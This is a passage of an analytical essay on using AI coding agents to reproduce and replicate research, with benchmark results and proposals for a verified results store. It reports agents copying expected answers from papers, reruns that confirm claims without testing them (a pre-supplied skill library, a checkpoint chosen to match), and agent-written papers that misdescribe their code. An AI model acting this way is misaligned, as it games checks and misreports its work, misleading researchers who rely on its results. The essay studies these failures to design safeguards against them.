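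### Judging whether a result reproduces

Early evidence on using language models to reproduce research was discouraging. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* reports an experiment in which 288 researchers in 103 teams reproduced published results and looked for coding errors. Some teams let ChatGPT lead, some used it as an assistant and some worked without it. The teams that let it lead did worse than those that used it as an assistant, and the assisted teams did no better than those that worked without it.

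Coding agents have since become much better at this work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks based on the code and data from 54 papers. A typical task was to report a particular coefficient. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks, often because a software package was missing or a file path worked only on the original author's computer. Newer models would probably have less trouble with these problems.

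Ten of the tasks lacked essential data or code, so the right response was to report that the result could not be reproduced. Each agent attempted these tasks three times under three conditions. In one condition, the prompt described agreement with the paper as the expected outcome and instructed the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the published ones.

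| What the agent received | Missing material correctly reported, Claude Code | Missing material correctly reported, Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data only | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and the paper | 63% | 90% |
| Code, data, the paper and a prompt expecting agreement | 70% | 60% |

Claude Code's score fell from 100% to 63% when it received the paper with an ordinary prompt, and was 70% with the confirmatory prompt. Alizadeh and colleagues present the fall to 70% as an effect of the prompt, but the confirmatory prompt probably didn't lower the score any further. Codex did get worse with the confirmatory prompt, from 27 correct responses in 30 to 18. When the agents got these tasks wrong, they tended to take numbers from the paper. Ten tasks are too few for precise percentages, but the results show that an agent that can see the expected answer may simply return it.

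Copying also makes the agents' scores on the other 211 tasks harder to interpret. When Codex had the paper and the confirmatory prompt, its overall accuracy rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, and it almost always produced an answer. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the pressure made it keep working despite errors. But the right answers to these tasks were generally in the paper, so copying them would also have raised its score.

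The benchmark also has no tasks in which the original code produces a different number from the one reported, which is the most important case for a store to catch. Its tasks cover only results that reproduce and results with missing materials.

A store should therefore hide the reported result from the agent that reruns the study. The agent submits its own number, and a separate program compares the two and applies the decision rule from the plan. The store should also hide details that identify the study. On 54 tasks from an older benchmark, CORE-Bench, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when they could see the papers' titles and authors. When Alizadeh and colleagues removed this information, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%.

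### Rebuilding an experiment from the paper

Running the original code repeats any mistakes in it, so rebuilding the experiment from its description is a more demanding test. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Faraday that was trained to do this. Faraday is a language model with 27 billion parameters that directs a much larger coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5.

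Each of the 310 tasks uses a paper with one results figure removed. The agent has an hour, with one seventh of a graphics processor, to run the experiment and produce the missing figure. If the original experiment was too large, the agent has to design a faithful smaller version. The tasks come from 100 papers on machine learning and its scientific uses, and Faraday trained on 242 of the tasks.

An automated judge scored each attempt on how well it matched the figure, supported the paper's claim and implemented the experiment, and on its use of compute and scientific integrity. Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of the 68 tasks kept out of training. Its average score on those 68 tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

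These scores depend on a judge whose rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement averaged 0.19 between the judge and the experts and 0.30 between two experts. Agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks, because Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed. They also gave experts 41 cases in which the judge strongly preferred Faraday, and the experts preferred it to both rivals in 29. This supports the judge when its preference is strong but doesn't show that experts would prefer Faraday's work on average.

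Some of the rivals' reruns seemed to confirm a claim without testing it. One paper tested whether skills that an agent had learned in a game would help it with new crafting tasks. Claude's best attempt gave the agent a ready-made library that included the skills needed for those tasks, so the agent didn't have to learn anything. Codex steered a neural network towards the desired behaviour in another rerun, then picked a saved version that showed the published result. Both reruns could count as successful if a store checked only whether the new figure resembled the old one.

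Reruns also fail on results that are probably true. Falck and colleagues report that Faraday failed to replicate several papers whose results they were confident in, and they don't treat any of its failures as evidence against the original work. An hour of computing may be too little to reproduce an effect, and papers leave out important details.

Kohler and colleagues had agents rewrite the analyses of 48 verified social science papers, and the results give a rough measure of this problem. Even for the three best agents, only a little over 70% of the new coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence intervals, so a gate that required this could reject almost 30% of sound results. More than 85% of the coefficients had the right sign, but matching the sign is too weak a test on its own, because a coefficient that is pure noise will match half the time.

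In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, a search leaves 80 true results and 486 false ones, and a competent replication on new data passes 64 of the true results and 24 of the false ones. If the rerunning agent botches 30% of its attempts, and a botched attempt never passes, about 45 true results and 17 false ones remain. The share that is true is still about 72%, but the store now excludes 35 of the 80 true results instead of 16.

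For this reason, a failed rerun should leave a result "not confirmed" rather than "refuted". The store could allow another attempt if the first one crashed or missed a positive control, since neither depends on whether the rerun supported the claim. It shouldn't allow one merely because the result was negative, since a second attempt raises a false result's chance of passing at least once from 5% to almost 10%.

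### What agreement is worth when errors are shared

The 72% figure depends on the assumption that the original and the rerun make independent errors, so that a false result has only a 5% chance of passing the rerun. Shared flaws raise that chance. If they let half of the 486 false results pass, 243 false results enter the store alongside the 64 true ones, and 21% of the results that enter are true.

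| Share of false results that pass the rerun | True results left | False results left | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 64 | 24 | 72% |
| 10% | 64 | 49 | 57% |
| 20% | 64 | 97 | 40% |
| 50% | 64 | 243 | 21% |
| 80% | 64 | 389 | 14% |

Even a modest number of shared flaws makes a rerun much less useful, because so many of the original results are false. If 80% of the false results pass, the rerun is useless because it removes the same proportion of true and false results, leaving the true share at 14%.

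The 50% figure is an illustration, but shared flaws of roughly that size are easy to imagine. The faulty t-test that Sargsyan examined, for example, gave a false positive 37% of the time. If both agents use that test, about 180 of the 486 false results will pass the rerun even on new data, and only about 26% of the results that pass will be true.

More reruns don't fix a flaw that every rerun repeats. If errors were independent, a second rerun would leave about 51 true results and one false one, so 98% of the remaining results would be true. But if 243 false results have such a flaw, they will all pass again while another 13 true results fail by chance, and the share of true results will fall from 21% to 17%.

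Luck is also a shared flaw if the rerun uses the original data, since the same chance pattern will be there again. Re-execution would therefore pass nearly all 486 false results in this example. (Replaying the agent can reveal that it searched for a favourable analysis, but doesn't test whether the finding holds on new data.)

Nobody has measured how often research agents repeat one another's errors in reruns, but there is related evidence from models that act as reviewers and judges. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which nine model judges made the same errors so often that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. If every pair of judges was equally correlated, that figure implies a correlation of about 0.44, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the panel's value above about 2.3 votes.

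### Making a rerun more independent

The most obvious remedy is to use another model family. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families, and recording each judgement before the reviewers see one another's. These rules would also suit reruns, but Törnberg offers them as proposals to test.

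*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gives some idea of how much using a second model family changes the results. Agents re-estimated the findings of ten papers using many defensible analyses, and then agents built on another company's model repeated the whole assessment. The two sets of agents reached the same verdict on six papers. On another, both found that nearly every estimate had the published sign, but they disagreed about significance because the second set used a stricter test. The second set also mistakenly compared estimates for one effect with the published direction of another, an error the first set had not made.

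These differences suggest that two model families don't make all the same mistakes. But nobody knew the correct verdicts, so some of the six agreements could be shared errors. In the many-analyst experiment, Claude Code and Codex also chose methods more similar to each other's than to those of human teams, so using a second family probably removes only some of the shared errors.

Withholding the original code prevents the rerunning agent from inheriting the code's bugs. But small undocumented choices can then change the numbers, as in the earlier test with 72 published coefficients. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that agents without the code almost never matched the exact figures, even when they could see the published table. A store therefore can't require an exact match from an agent that hasn't seen the code. If such an agent does match the figures exactly in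 a complicated analysis, the store should check whether the agent copied them.

If the agent's result differs from the original, the agent can compare its program with the original code after submitting and find out why. The store should keep the first submission on record whatever the comparison shows, because otherwise the agent could adjust its program until its result matched the original.

New data offer the best protection against chance results, and the genetics findings show how well replication can work with new samples and strict rules. There is much less evidence on agents replicating studies this way. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) contains only 19 claims, and its developers collected and packaged the new data beforehand. A larger project covers finance, where new data accumulate without experiments. According to Schwartz and colleagues, Muravyev used a language-model pipeline to reconstruct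 the main results of 1,328 articles, then re-estimated 1,005 of them on data from after the original study period.

In machine learning, it is usually easy to rerun an experiment with new seeds and test items, but this doesn't correct a faulty answer key or an untuned baseline. For an important claim, the new items should come from a different source, and someone other than the original agent should tune the baseline.

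A store can also make a named agent responsible for each check. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), separate agents audited each step. In the first round, the agent auditing the implementation found errors that needed fixing in 49 papers, and no paper's analyses could pass the final check until the agents had fixed them. But 108 serious findings across 69 papers remained unresolved after the last round, and 14 of them could change estimates.

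The audits caught errors, but without a comparison group they don't show that naming a responsible agent was the reason. Blocking the analyses until someone fixed the errors may have mattered more. Naming an agent also doesn't make the audit more independent if that agent runs on the same model as the original agent. The store should choose the agent at random, so that a submitter can't pick an agreeable one.

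If a store can afford only one of these remedies, it should choose fresh data, because luck produces most of the false results in the example. Using a different model family and withholding the original code address mistakes that would recur even with fresh data, and both add little to the cost of a rerun.

A store can also measure how independent its reruns are by planting claims with a known flaw, such as an answer key with deliberate mistakes that favour one method, and counting how many reruns agree with the false result. That count would give the store its own value for the first column of the table above, but only for the kinds of flaw it planted.

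### What the original has to supply

Others can repeat an agent's result only if the agent leaves enough material behind. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what 24 research systems had made public. They found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small and includes a few systems from chemistry and materials science. Ding and colleagues also looked at nine systems that run a complete research loop by themselves. Only one had its results validated externally within the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

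A re-execution needs the original seeds to reproduce a run exactly, while an independent rerun should draw new ones. The agent's traces show which runs it left out of its paper.

A paper is an especially poor substitute for these records when an agent wrote it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) analyses an automated judge's verdicts on papers from nine research agents. The judge found that the agents' papers did not match their code in 52% of the relevant checks. It could not trace the papers' numbers in 38%, and it found hard-coded values in only 1%. The newest OpenAI model in the comparison never failed the check for whether paper and code matched, while six of the nine agents failed it more than half the time.

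If the paper misdescribes the method, an agent that rebuilds the experiment from the paper will test something the original agent never ran. A disagreement between the results would still show that something is wrong, but agreement would be little evidence about the original experiment. The store should compare the paper with the code before it pays for a rerun, preferably with access to the logs. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a test in which automated verifiers with execution logs caught nearly all planted execution failures but were worse at finding mismatches between paper and code.

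Clear instructions probably help too. In the *Psychological Science* project, teams fully reproduced 87.5% of articles from the final dataset when the package had a clear README (the file that explains how to use it), 48.3% when the README was unclear, and 50.0% when there was none. But only about 16 packages had a clear README, and researchers who write clear instructions may also write better code, so the README may not explain the whole difference.

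Some teams also found packages that seemed to have changed after publication, which made it hard to tell whether an error was in the original. Brodeur and colleagues recommend repositories that keep permanent versions. A repository for agents could save the raw data, code, software environment, seeds and full log when it receives a result, and record a hash of each. Agents could then submit corrections as new versions without altering the old ones.

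### What a rerun costs

A rerun is usually much cheaper than the work that led to the claim, because it repeats only the final test. AgentRxiv's 40-paper search cost about $124, while one more study of its best technique would have cost around $3. Prime Intellect's agents made about 10,000 training runs, so testing their final version and the previous record on 20 new seeds each would have added 40 runs, or about 0.4%.

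The saving is smaller if the original was a single planned test. Suppose retesting each of the 1,000 hypotheses takes as much work as testing it did. If the store has to rerun 566 results because the agents p-hacked, the reruns add 57% to the original work. If the agents follow preregistered plans, only 125 results need a rerun, which adds 12.5%.

Agents can sometimes make the rerun faster than the original. In 496 economics articles, the workflow from Schwartz and colleagues cut the time for a calculation by more than a factor of ten without losing accuracy. Because the faster versions used a different implementation or algorithm, matching results also provide some protection against bugs in the original code.

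Large training runs are difficult to replicate because repeating one costs as much as the original. Faraday's approach of testing a smaller version is affordable, but the effect may grow, shrink or disappear with scale. The store could label such a result "established" at the size the rerun tested. An agent that wants to use the result at full scale could then decide whether a larger rerun is worth the money.

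Human judgement can cost more than the rerun. Falck and colleagues paid experts £150 per task to rank three or six replication attempts, about the cost of producing 60 AgentRxiv papers. Having people check every rerun would be too expensive at that price, but they could check a random sample and the cases where two model families disagree.

Automated checkers have become cheap enough to screen every submission before any rerun. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested language models on finding errors in policy evaluation research. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. In July 2026 one model found 99% in papers with a single error. The lowest price at which a checker could find half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. A checker that finds this many errors could prevent many wasted reruns, provided it doesn't raise too many false alarms,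 but it can't detect when a correct analysis produced its result by chance.

The store could also wait until another agent wants to rely on a result, then rerun the test before that agent builds on it. Many results will never be used, so they would never need a rerun. Charging the original submitter for the rerun would discourage agents from uploading dozens of lucky results in the hope that one passes.
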